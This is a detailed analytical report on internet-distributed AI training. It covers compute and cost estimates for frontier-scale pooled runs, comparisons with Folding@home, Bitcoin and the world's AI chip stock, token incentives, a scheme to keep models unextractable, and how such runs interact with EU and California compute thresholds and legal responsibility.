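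Projects can push the methods further than Epoch AI's example does. A run of Grok 4's size would need a model about 91 times larger than INTELLECT-1 at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. With 500 inner steps per round, Epoch AI's rule gives about 8 minutes of computing per round. With messages as compact as Covenant-72B's, each exchange would take about 17 minutes over INTELLECT-1's connections. Connections twice as fast would bring that down almost to the computing time, which supports Epoch AI's optimism about bandwidth. This estimate assumes that the nodes can combine their updates without the growing downloads of Covenant-72B's method. Each copy of the model would also take about 3.7 terabytes at 32 bits per number, so a node would have to be a small cluster, or several machines would have to share a copy.

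Mixture-of-experts models would make the exchange harder still, because nodes have to synchronise the inactive parameters too. Charles and colleagues simulated DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and no further compression. They found that each copy of Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model would need a connection of 2 gigabits per second to spend half its time computing. Each copy of DeepSeek-V3 would need 4.3 gigabits per second, even though its training took only about a tenth as much compute as Llama 3's.

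## How much compute could be pooled, and who would pay for it

Even with perfect connections, the size of an internet-distributed run is limited by how much training compute separate owners could and would supply to one project over about 100 days. Epoch AI's estimates of this limit range from 2e25 to 3e27 FLOP, or 1/25 to 6 times Grok 4's training compute. The range is wide because the lower figure is based on what volunteers once donated, and the upper one on what people have spent in the hope of profit.

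### How many machines a frontier-sized run would need

Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP, which over 100 days means 5.8e19 FLOP/s. The settings that Lidin and colleagues report for Covenant-72B show how much of this one server can supply. Each node took 30 steps per round, with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each step. A round lasted 1,270 seconds, made up of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. With all 20 places filled, the network's speed works out as follows:

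- Tokens per round: 20 × 192 × 2,048 × 30 ≈ 236 million
- Tokens per second: 236 million ÷ 1,270 ≈ 186,000
- FLOP/s: 6 × 72 billion × 186,000 ≈ 8.0e16

A run of Grok 4's size would need about 720 times that speed, which means 14,400 such nodes, or 115,000 B200s. The project would have to attract more nodes than that, because some updates go unused. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 nodes submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs applied to the model. At that ratio, the project would need about 21,000 nodes. If splitting the work among so many copies of the model meant using six times as much compute for the same result, as Epoch AI estimates, matching Grok 4's effective compute would take nearly 700,000 B200s.

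Better software could reduce these numbers. A B200 can do about 2.25e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but each one in Covenant-72B averaged 5e14, or 22% of that. The organisers gave every node the same 20 minutes to compute, so faster nodes may have finished early and waited. At 40% utilization, 64,000 B200s would be enough, not counting any quality penalty.

Epoch AI's figure for this network, 9e17 FLOP/s, is 11 times higher than the calculation above. Epoch AI may have counted the top speed of every active machine, since 24.4 nodes with eight B200s each, at 4.5e15 FLOP/s per B200 in 8-bit arithmetic, come to 8.8e17. But it calls the figure "effective throughput", which should exclude speed that the chips never reach. A misplaced power of ten is at least as likely. Later in the same article, Epoch AI writes that today's largest networks could grow 30-fold to match Folding@home, a volunteer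 project, and 3,000-fold to match a gigawatt data centre. Those multiples imply a present speed of 8e16 to 1e17, which agrees with Covenant-72B's settings.

The numbers are much larger for consumer hardware. In its most stable period, the Pluralis-8B run processed 171,500 tokens a second, or about 8.8e15 FLOP/s, according to Avraham and colleagues. About 61 outside machines and 44 of the company's own were working at any one time. A run of Grok 4's size would need 6,500 times that speed, or nearly 690,000 machines in the same mix.

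Even that is optimistic, because Pluralis's own machines were more powerful than most of the others. In the five stages open to outsiders, the chips reached about 20% of their top speed. If Pluralis's machines in those stages matched the ones it used elsewhere, the average outside machine contributed about 5.8e13 FLOP/s, and a frontier-sized run would need a million of them working at any given time. Pluralis used 330 outside machines over the run to keep about 61 working at a time. With the same turnover, more than 5 million machines would have to take part in a frontier-sized run at some point.

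### Folding@home, Bitcoin and the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates how much compute a distributed training project might gather by looking at the largest volunteer computing project, the Bitcoin network, and the total stock of AI chips.

| Yardstick | Size | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43e18 FLOP/s | 2.1e25 | 44 |
| Bitcoin's equipment, if its owners had bought AI chips instead | $30 billion, or about one gigawatt | 2.6e27 | 5,400 |
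| Every AI chip in the world in late 2025 | 15.7 million H100-equivalents | 5.4e28 | 110,000 |

(The first two rows use Epoch AI's assumptions, and Epoch AI rounds the second total to 3e27. The third row assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. Grok 4's multiple is about 1,000.)

Folding@home runs protein simulations on volunteers' home computers. In spring 2020, when it was studying the COVID-19 virus, it became faster than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, according to HotHardware's *Folding@home Tops World's Fastest Supercomputer With 2.4 ExaFLOPS For COVID-19 Research*. A hundred days at that speed would produce about as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

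But part of that speed comes from how the project counts. Graphics chips can compute sines and exponentials in fewer operations than ordinary processors, so Folding@home keeps a second count, called x86 FLOPS, of the operations an ordinary processor would have needed for the same work. The project introduced this count to make comparisons with other computers fairer, and acknowledged in *FLOPS* that it would raise the total. AnandTech's *Folding at home reaches exascale* (2020) lists Windows machines at 6.8e17 FLOP/s by the native count and 1.38e18 by the x86 count on 25 March 2020. The headline total that day was 1.5e18, so it must have been an x86 figure, and the later peak probably was too. The native count is the right one for training, and using it would halve the 100-day total to about 1e25 FLOP.

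The total also includes every machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days. AnandTech notes that these machines were never all switched on at once. A user in the Folding@home forum thread *Statistics (not the usual...)* added that some had already dropped out and others might have been counted twice.

Lower numerical precision, by contrast, would increase the compute available for training. PC Gamer's *Folding@Home is now equivalent to an exascale supercomputer* (2020) compared the project's first 1e18 FLOP/s with 62,500 Titan RTX graphics cards working at single (32-bit) precision. Training mostly uses 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster on cards with special circuits for multiplying matrices. The same number of participants with today's cards would do considerably better.

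The computers in a training pool would still have to work together, which Folding@home's never did. The project's researchers divide a long simulation into pieces that run "completely independently of one another", in the words of *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*. A slow machine delays only its own piece, and a machine with little memory gets a piece that fits. To join Pluralis-8B, a machine needed 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection, which few home computers had in 2020. AnandTech counted nearly 430,000 graphics chips in Folding@home. Even if those chips did all the work and the project's 4.63 million processor cores did none, each chip averaged only about 3.5e12 FLOP/s. At its peak, the project was as fast as about 4,900 of the B200s that trained Covenant-72B.

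The Bitcoin comparison is about money, because mining machines can't be used for training. Miners earn coins by repeatedly computing a function called a hash, on chips that can do nothing else. Epoch AI multiplied the network's speed, 943 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10¹⁸ hashes), by the $30 million that the mining company IREN said it costs to add one exahash per second. That gives about $28 billion, nearly two-thirds of it for the machines. To reach the total in the table, a training project would have to persuade people to spend the same amount again on different hardware.

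Miners could reuse their buildings and electricity supply. By IREN's figures, the mining network draws about 14 gigawatts, far more than any AI data centre. But a gigawatt of AI capacity costs around $30 billion in Epoch AI's comparison, so filling all the mining sites with AI chips would cost more than $400 billion.

Epoch AI also assumes that the $30 billion would buy a single efficient data centre, capable of 3e20 FLOP/s with 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization. This is generous even for a data centre, because it corresponds to about 500,000 H100s, while the largest sites have about 300,000 according to the same article. With 16-bit arithmetic and Covenant-72B's 22% utilization, the same chips would do 9.5e26 FLOP in 100 days, about twice the compute used to train Grok 4. A sixfold quality penalty would reduce their effective compute to about a third of Grok 4's.

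Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a closer match for consumer hardware because people mined it with ordinary graphics cards until 2022. According to *GPT@home*, by Gensyn, a start-up building a network for decentralized training, Ethereum at its peak used about 70 terawatt-hours of electricity a year across several million GPUs. These figures are hard to reconcile. Seventy terawatt-hours a year is an average of 8 gigawatts, so if there were 5 million GPUs, each would have drawn 1,600 watts, several times what a gaming card uses. Ethereum must have had many more cards or used much less power.

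In either case, payment was enough to keep more than a million graphics cards running, about as many as a frontier-sized run would need. But mining was an easier job, because the cards needed very little data from the internet. Most of them also had far less than 24 gigabytes of memory.

Of Epoch AI's comparisons, only the stock of AI chips consists entirely of suitable hardware. A run of Grok 4's size would need 115,000 B200s, equivalent to about 260,000 H100s at 16-bit speeds, or 1.7% of the stock. A sixfold quality penalty would raise this to 10%, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimated for all of OpenAI at the end of 2025.

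Very little of this stock belongs to people who might join a pooled run. The count covers Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and the last two are mostly in their makers' own data centres. Epoch AI suggests that a significant fraction could sit idle for long periods, but does not estimate how much. Short gaps between jobs are of little use, because a new node has to download the model and catch up before it contributes. An owner with a server free for weeks can rent it out, so the project has to offer something better than the market price.

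### How long growth could continue

If pooled runs grew 20-fold a year, they would reach the limit Epoch AI sees for their growth in less than three years, rather than the three to six years it suggests.

Counting from Covenant-72B in March 2026, pooled runs would reach Folding@home's total in mid-2027 and Bitcoin's in early 2029. If frontier runs grow four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, they will be several hundred times larger than the pooled run in mid-2027 and 26 to 58 times larger in early 2029. Pooled runs would therefore use up even the Bitcoin-sized budget before they caught up.

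A project that obtained every AI chip in the table could continue the trend for 3.9 years. Even if the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales recently have, the pooled run would need about 30% of the world's AI computing power for 100 days when the two trends met after five years. The largest frontier run would need another 30%.

Slower growth could last longer. At 4.8-fold a year, the growth rate from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, pooled runs would reach Folding@home's total after 2.4 years and Bitcoin's after 5.5. At that rate, however, the gap with frontier runs would hardly narrow.

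### Volunteers

People donated computer time to Folding@home to help in an emergency. HotHardware reported that participation had grown sharply within a month, and the project's speed more than doubled between late March and its peak. People are unlikely to donate as generously to train a company's language model. Even Gensyn, which wants to use ordinary devices for training, accepts that volunteer projects stay smaller than commercial ones because volunteers pay the costs themselves.

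Volunteers have trained AI systems before, though. Gensyn cites Leela Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. From 2017 to 2021, volunteers' computers played more than ten million games between copies of the program, which learned from the results. Each computer could play its games without waiting for the others, much as INTELLECT-2's contributors could attempt mathematics problems separately. If volunteers do help train large language models, they would be most useful for reinforcement learning.

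Pluralis-8B gives some idea of how many people are interested in contributing compute. Its public dashboard ranked contributors by how much they had done, and 612 clients tried to join a run with 60 places. Clients that got in had typically been trying for almost six hours, and one in ten of them had been trying for two days or more. But on a typical day only a few dozen clients were trying to join, and half of those that never got in stopped trying within eight minutes. The 612 clients were plenty for a test of the software, but a run that used a million machines at once would need about 1,600 times as many.

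### Token rewards

Covenant-72B rewarded its contributors through Bittensor, a blockchain that issues the cryptocurrency TAO. Lidin and colleagues credit the rewards with keeping the number of nodes close to the maximum, because they gave newcomers a reason to join quickly whenever others left. This is good evidence that tokens can attract powerful servers, at least for a run of that size.

A frontier-sized run would cost about a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or about $2 an hour. At that price, counting a B200 as 2.3 H100s, Covenant-72B's machine time was worth about $1.2 million, or $1.7 million including the nodes whose updates went unused. The 115,000 B200s needed for a run of Grok 4's size would cost about $1.3 billion over 100 days. This is more than two and a half times what Grok 4 cost, because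 it assumes the chips would run as they did for Covenant-72B, at a smaller fraction of their top speed than Grok 4's. A sixfold quality penalty would raise the cost to nearly $8 billion.

Tokens can cover such a cost only if somebody wants to buy them. Gensyn argues that a network can start by giving early contributors large rewards and reduce them later, since the currency may gain value as the network grows. It also warns that rewards can attract more computers than anyone has a use for. Bitcoin avoids part of this problem because mining maintains the currency that the miners are paid in. A training network instead produces a model, and Lidin and colleagues released Covenant-72B under a licence that lets anyone use it for free. When the model is free, demand for the tokens must come from buyers who expect some other income or a higher token price later.

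Contributors also depend on the people who run the network. In April 2026, a month after reporting its record run, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, said the network's promise that no single entity controls it was a lie, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. The company accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending its emissions, the newly issued tokens that fund rewards, and of using token sales to put pressure on it. Steeves replied that he has no power to suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15% after Covenant AI announced its exit. The pay of someone who had committed an expensive server to a 100-day run would have fallen by the same percentage.

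### Models that no participant can copy

Pluralis Research wants contributors to earn money from the finished model instead. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) note that training a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying it costs almost nothing. If every participant has a copy, any of them can sell access without sharing the income, and contributors have little hope of recovering their costs. Long and colleagues propose never letting any one participant hold the whole model. This would make it what economists call excludable, meaning its producers could keep out people who don't pay. Customers would pay the network to run the model, and the network would divide the income among the people who supplied the computing power.

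Splitting the model into stages, as Pluralis-8B did, does not achieve this by itself. An attacker could keep leaving and rejoining under new names, copy a different stage each time and eventually assemble the whole model. To prevent this, the software regularly changes the stages so that old copies stop fitting together. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its output by a matrix V, and the next begins by multiplying by a matrix U. The software picks a random invertible matrix T, replaces V with VT and replaces U with T⁻¹U. Since

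VT × T⁻¹U = VU,

the complete model gives the same answers as before. But a V copied before several such changes no longer works with a U copied after them. The attacker must now collect every stage within three consecutive periods between changes. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of managing this as about

(N − 2) × (3pR)ˢ,

where N is the number of periods, p the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies of each stage and s the number of stages. For example, take a network with 30 stages, 10 copies of each and an attacker who controls 3 of the 300 machines. Over a million periods, the chance is about 2 in 10 billion. Without the changes, the attacker would almost certainly succeed.

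In tests on existing models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 changes had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. The method added 1.6% to training time. Long and colleagues also tried to repair a set of mismatched stages by training them further, which took at least 60% as much text as training from scratch.

But this protection weakens as the network grows. The formula gives a small chance only if R is small, and Long and colleagues expect R to be between 3 and 100. A model as large as the biggest Llama 3 would need about 330 stages on machines like those in Pluralis-8B, so a million machines would hold about 3,000 copies of each stage. An attacker with about 2,100 machines, placed at random, could expect to have at least one in every stage at the same moment. Changing the matrices doesn't prevent this attack, because stages copied at the same moment fit together.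 The network would have to detect that the 2,100 machines belonged to one person. Buying or renting that many gaming computers costs far less than training the model.

Long and colleagues also argue that an attack costing more than a tenth of the original training would probably be beyond any individual or small group. A tenth of Grok 4's training cost is $49 million, which many companies could afford. A project's organiser may also have access that its participants lack. Pluralis's own services saved the state of Pluralis-8B to cloud storage every 500 steps, which presumably let the company assemble the whole model.

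The scheme also needs customers. Few people would pay for a model of Covenant-72B's quality while better ones are free to download, so contributors would have to finance a much larger run before they knew whether it would earn anything. A paid model would also give up open weights, one of the main attractions of pooled training for its supporters. Epoch AI expects decentralized projects to produce larger open models, but only if they continue to release their weights.

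### The case for idle hardware

Advocates argue that pooled training should be cheap because the machines already exist. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer, claims that facilities maintenance and cooling make up around half of a data centre's total cost. It argues that a network of privately owned computers would avoid these costs, use cheap electricity wherever its members live, need no new buildings and be hard for a government to seize. The article also says that decentralized training has proved cheaper per run than training in a data centre, but it gives no source for this or for the estimate of maintenance and cooling costs. It describes Pluralis-8B as using thousands of GPUs, but Avraham and colleagues counted 330 outside machines over the whole run.

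The argument is sound for a gaming computer that would otherwise be switched off, since its owner has already paid for it and only the electricity costs extra. But a computer that draws 500 watts uses 1,200 kilowatt-hours in 100 days, which costs $180 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a million computers, the bill would be $180 million, more than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for the cost of training Grok 4. If the method also needed three times as much computation to reach the same quality, the electricity alone would cost more than training Grok 4 did. Volunteers might not mind paying $180 each, but a project that had to reimburse them would save little or nothing.

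The largest internet-distributed runs have not relied on idle home computers. Servers like those used for Covenant-72B need cooling and a building. Many contributors to Pluralis-8B probably either rented their machines or gave up income from renting them out, so the hardware was not free.

So far start-ups have covered part of the cost of pooled runs themselves, as Pluralis did by supplying more than half of the computing power for its run. Epoch AI doubts that companies able to afford frontier compute will train over the internet, because they can build more efficient data centres. Likewise, an investor prepared to spend $1.3 billion on a pooled run could pay for two runs like Grok 4's in a data centre and have money left over, so they would need a reason other than cost, such as a belief that the network's tokens will gain value.

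Google DeepMind's research on decentralized training is weak evidence against this, although Fair Observer treats it as a sign that opinion is changing. Epoch AI explains such work at Google and Meta more mundanely, saying that the same techniques help a company reuse older chips and keep a run going when hardware fails.

Fair Observer makes a better economic case for specialised models. A biology or materials science laboratory may have its own data and expertise and need much less computation than a frontier company. Folding@home's total, even when halved to adjust for how the project counts, is about 20 times what Covenant-72B used. A scientific project whose cause people care about could do a lot with that much computation, and its volunteers would not need the model to earn money.

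## What pooled training would mean for compute thresholds

Pooled runs are unlikely to match frontier runs this decade, but the main laws on large AI models also apply to models below the frontier. Their duties begin at a compute threshold, a fixed level of training compute that the largest runs have already passed. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but it is useful to regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

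Some proposals also set thresholds for hardware. These apply to the computing power someone keeps in one place, whatever they use it for, while model thresholds apply to the total computation in one run, wherever it happens. A very large run in a data centre needs a very large site, so it is likely to cross both thresholds. A pooled run could cross the model threshold without any site crossing the hardware threshold, because it can combine many small machines in different places.

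### The thresholds in law and in a proposed treaty

The EU has two compute thresholds for AI models. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 1e23 FLOP. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), regulators presume that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

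California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 1e26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a short report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 1e26.

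The federal government also used compute thresholds while Executive Order 14110 was in force, from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The order required developers to report training runs above 1e26 FLOP, or above 1e23 FLOP if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty with the strictest thresholds. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 1e22 and 1e24. It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.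 Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

Pooled runs have already passed the lowest of these levels. Covenant-72B used 4.8e23 FLOP, almost five times the level at which the EU normally treats a language model as general-purpose. All four runs in the record used more than 1e22 FLOP, so each would have needed approval under the treaty. Each of Covenant-72B's servers had eight B200s, equal to about 18 H100s, and would have been slightly over the hardware limit. INTELLECT-1's servers had eight H100s each and would have been well under it.

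### Crossing a threshold without catching up

The time until a pooled run crosses a threshold depends only on its distance from the present record and on how fast the record grows:

years to cross = ln(threshold ÷ 4.8e23) ÷ ln(growth factor).

The table measures time from March 2026, when Covenant-72B's developers reported the model. The 20-fold rate is Epoch AI's long-run figure, and the fivefold rate is close to the growth between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B.

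| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it applies | Multiple of Covenant-72B | At 20-fold growth a year | At fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 2.1 | 0.2 years (June 2026) | 0.5 years (August 2026) |
| 1e25 | EU, systemic risk | 21 | 1.0 year (March 2027) | 1.9 years (early 2028) |
| 1e26 | California and New York | 208 | 1.8 years (end of 2027) | 3.3 years (mid-2029) |

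Pooled runs could cross the thresholds on the dates in the last column without gaining on the frontier. If frontier runs also grew fivefold a year, they would still be nearly 3,000 times larger than pooled runs in 2029, when a pooled run would cross California's threshold. A regulator who asks only when pooled runs will catch up could conclude that the problem is decades away, or will never arise, and then be surprised within a few years by a model above the legal threshold.

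The dates may well be too early. At either growth rate, a pooled run should have passed 1e24 FLOP by the end of August 2026, but none on record has. If no larger run appears by the end of the year, the record will have grown an average of 2.7-fold a year since INTELLECT-1. If it continues to grow at that rate, pooled runs would cross 1e25 FLOP in early 2030 and 1e26 in 2032.

The two legal thresholds look further apart when compared with the supply of computing power than with growth rates. A hundred days of Folding@home at its peak would come to about 1e25 FLOP, counted in the way that suits training. A volunteer effort as large as the biggest in history could therefore just about reach the EU's threshold, if its machines could work together, but it would fall well short of California's 1e26. Reaching that would probably take paid contributors or a very large donor. The hardware that Bitcoin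 miners could have bought with their money would supply roughly 10 to 26 times California's threshold, depending on how efficiently it ran.

Compute thresholds apply to the total compute used in training, so a slow network can cross one by running for longer. With all 20 places filled, Covenant-72B's network would need about four years to reach 1e25 FLOP and 40 years to reach 1e26. Its methods and chips would be out of date long before then.

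A pooled run that crosses 1e25 would also produce a weaker model than a data-centre run with the same amount of computation. The laws count the computation that went into training, not effective compute. If splitting the work among many copies of the model wasted half of it, a pooled model at the EU's threshold would be only as good as one trained with 5e24 in a data centre. About three in ten of the updates that nodes submitted for Covenant-72B went unused, and California's SB 53 doesn't specify whether such work counts as computing power used to train the model.

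In the EU, a provider can try to show that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP doesn't belong in the higher category. The category is for models that match the most advanced ones of the day, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. A pooled project whose model was years behind could use test results to make a strong case. The project would bear the burden of proof, and its duties would continue until the Commission agreed. The Commission does not accept promises to add safeguards as a reason to reclassify a model.

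### Whether dangerous models need much compute

The case for governing AI through compute rests on three premises:

1. A model needs a great deal of training compute to become dangerous.
2. That much computation can only happen at large sites.
3. Each large site has an owner whom a regulator can identify and hold responsible.

Pooled training mainly challenges the premises about sites and owners. But better algorithms weaken the premise about compute, and they make pooled training matter sooner than one would expect from the size of its runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, matching today's 1e25 FLOP models would take 3.3e24 FLOP in one year, 1.1e24 in two and 3.7e23 in three. Covenant-72B used more than the last figure, so by the third year pooled projects could train such a model without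 growing.

So far, small projects don't seem to have benefited much from progress in training efficiency. Covenant-72B was about as good overall as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had released two years and eight months earlier. If the compute needed to match a given model fell threefold each year, it would have fallen about 19-fold in that time, from LLaMA-2-70B's 8.4e23 FLOP to about 4.5e22. Covenant-72B used about ten times that much. This is only one comparison, and Covenant AI was testing a new training method, not trying to build the best model for the money. But much of the progress comes from carefully chosen data and training recipes that the leading companies don't publish, so small projects may get these improvements years late.

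Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite another estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold by itself. Such a discovery would suddenly make existing thresholds far too high, and open projects could adopt the new design as soon as someone published it.

Falling compute needs are a reason to lower thresholds over time, but regulators are under pressure to raise them. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that there would be about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, so a regulator would have to either oversee all of them or raise the threshold. The 2027 figure ranges from 10 to 80 across Epoch AI's scenarios, but the number of models rises quickly in all of them.

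Both laws provide for updates. According to the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission must amend the EU's thresholds when technical developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, require it. From 2027, a California state department will recommend each year how to update the definition of a frontier model. The stated aim of both is to keep up with the most advanced models, which probably means higher thresholds. If California's threshold rose to a tenth of the largest run, for example, pooled projects would not cross it until they had closed most of the gap with the largest runs.

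This would spare pooled projects a lot of paperwork, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after better models appeared. The California legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

### Whether large runs need large sites

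A training run as large as Covenant-72B's no longer needs a large site. An average of about 17 servers contributed to the model at any one time, and no participant needed more than one. Nobody has shown that a run at the scale of Grok 4, which is a thousand times larger, is possible without large data centres, and gathering the machines for it would be very hard.

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify their treaty because AI chips are specialised and expensive and frontier development takes thousands of them. This argument is good for frontier runs but weaker for the treaty's own ban, which begins at about twice the compute of Covenant-72B, a run that used only about 135 chips at once. The treaty therefore depends heavily on its hardware threshold. Rahman, who works at the same institute, concludes from a simulation that hardware below proposed registration limits could in principle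 train models above the compute thresholds.

According to Epoch AI, pooled training limits which models a government can regulate if enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centres. Such rules can reliably cover only models trained with more compute than pooled projects can use, which today means more than roughly 5e23 FLOP. If the largest pooled runs grow fivefold a year, they will pass the EU's threshold in early 2028 and California's in mid-2029.

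*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* goes further.

The 2026 review of ways to monitor AI chips warns that even frontier runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and says governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

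Mueller's objection is strongest for gaming computers. Hundreds of millions of people own ordinary computers, and no government could track what each one calculates. But the largest pooled runs used data-centre chips, which come from a few manufacturers and cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A regulator could track most of those chips without controlling anyone's home computer. The warning about frontier runs also assumes growth that pooled projects have not maintained since INTELLECT-1.

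Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that fears about decentralized training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if they spread the work over many locations, and governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already record how much computing power their customers use, and could share these records to prevent anyone from hiding a large run by splitting it among several providers.

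This argument is convincing for frontier runs, but it doesn't settle the question for fixed thresholds. Far more than a dozen organisations could together supply a run of 1e25 FLOP, and the number grows as chips get faster. The same article adds that reinforcement learning could weaken the argument, because reinforcement learning needs neither huge sites nor new fibre-optic routes between them.

Pooled training is a poor way to keep a run secret, though, because a project that relies on strangers has to advertise for them. Covenant-72B's contributors registered on a public blockchain, and Pluralis-8B had a public dashboard that ranked its contributors. A run that needed a million gaming computers would be widely known. A single rich developer that secretly spread its own hardware over many places would be harder to detect. Better methods for training over slow connections would help such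 a developer too, but its run would not be pooled. For openly pooled runs, the main difficulty is deciding who must comply with the law.

### Who is legally responsible for a pooled run

In a data centre, one company usually controls the chips, the training and the finished model, but the chips in a permissionless run belong to dozens or hundreds of people the organiser may never have met.

EU law puts the duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a collaborative has a model developed by many individuals or organisations, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the collaborative itself, and regulators have to decide case by case. All the pooled runs so far had an obvious coordinator, such as Prime Intellect, Covenant AI or Pluralis Research. Someone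 who only lent a server would probably have no duties.

The coordinator should estimate training compute before a run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will exceed 1e25 FLOP. A pooled project can make this estimate because its organisers choose the model size and the amount of training text in advance. They are less sure of finishing on schedule, as the Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B runs showed. To allow for such uncertainty, providers whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring their compute under the guidelines.

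Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, even if it is free. But the law applies only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A start-up that pays contributors in tokens would find it hard to claim that its work was not commercial. Unpaid volunteers might have a better case.

The EU exempts open-source models from some requirements. If anyone may use, change and share a model, and its parameters are public, the provider doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The provider must still have a copyright policy and supply a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP loses these exemptions if it is classed as a systemic risk. A project based outside the EU would then have to appoint a representative there, which would give regulators someone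 to contact.

The relief also applies only if the model is free of charge. The Commission's examples of charging include a model available only on the provider's own platform, to users who pay for access. Pluralis plans to sell access to models that no participant can copy. Those models would not qualify, because users would pay for access and the parameters would not be public. Token rewards for contributors would probably not disqualify a model that anyone could download, because paying contributors is not the same as charging users.

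California's law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or "initiated the training" of, a model above the threshold. This wording suits pooled runs quite well, because an organiser can start a run without owning any chips. The text in AGORA has no exemption for open-source models, but it has two gaps that matter more for pooled projects than for large companies.

The law's revenue test limits its civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, to developers whose revenue, together with that of companies under common control, exceeds $500 million a year. Most organisers of pooled runs are small start-ups. Contributors could supply a huge amount of computing power in return for tokens, or for nothing, without adding to the organiser's revenue. A small organiser whose run passed 1e26 FLOP would still have to publish a report and disclose safety incidents, but would not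 face these penalties for failing to do so.

The other gap is that a developer only has to publish its report when it "deploys" a model, and sharing a model mainly to develop it does not count as deployment. In runs like INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every node holds a complete copy of the model, so strangers could have a model above the threshold on their own machines before the organiser had to publish anything about it. Large developers' plans must also cover how they protect unreleased models from theft. It is hard to see how a permissionless run could do this when it gives the model to everyone who takes part.

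Neither the EU's rules nor California's deal well with projects that improve an existing model, as INTELLECT-2 did. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of the original's training compute. The largest Llama 3 model took 3.8e25 FLOP by Meta's figure, so a third would be about 1.3e25, or 26 times what Covenant-72B used. In California, a developer apparently counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 1e26 operations. Pooled machines are best suited to reinforcement learning, so the work they do best could often fall outside both laws. The company that trained the original model would keep its duties, but it might not know about the changes.

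### Spreading capabilities and shutting models down

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* identifies several risks beyond the question of who complies. One is proliferation, since pooled training could give more people access to powerful models that no company had decided to release. This would matter most if the companies that now publish their models stopped doing so. At present, pooled training adds little to what is already available, because anyone who wants a strong open model can download a better one than Covenant-72B.

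Another risk is that nobody could turn a dangerous model off. Releasing a model's parameters already makes this difficult. But serving a large model to many users still takes specialised hardware, mostly in data centres, and a government could order their owners to stop. If a network of independent machines could both train and run a model, with no central service, the government would have no obvious person to order. People who work on decentralized AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

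The existing runs were still partly centralized, because their organisers ran services that decided whose work counted, and a court could have ordered them to stop. The dispute between Covenant AI and Bittensor also showed how much a supposedly leaderless network can depend on a few people. But Prime Intellect and others aim to remove these central services, so policy cannot safely rely on a control that exists only because the software is unfinished.

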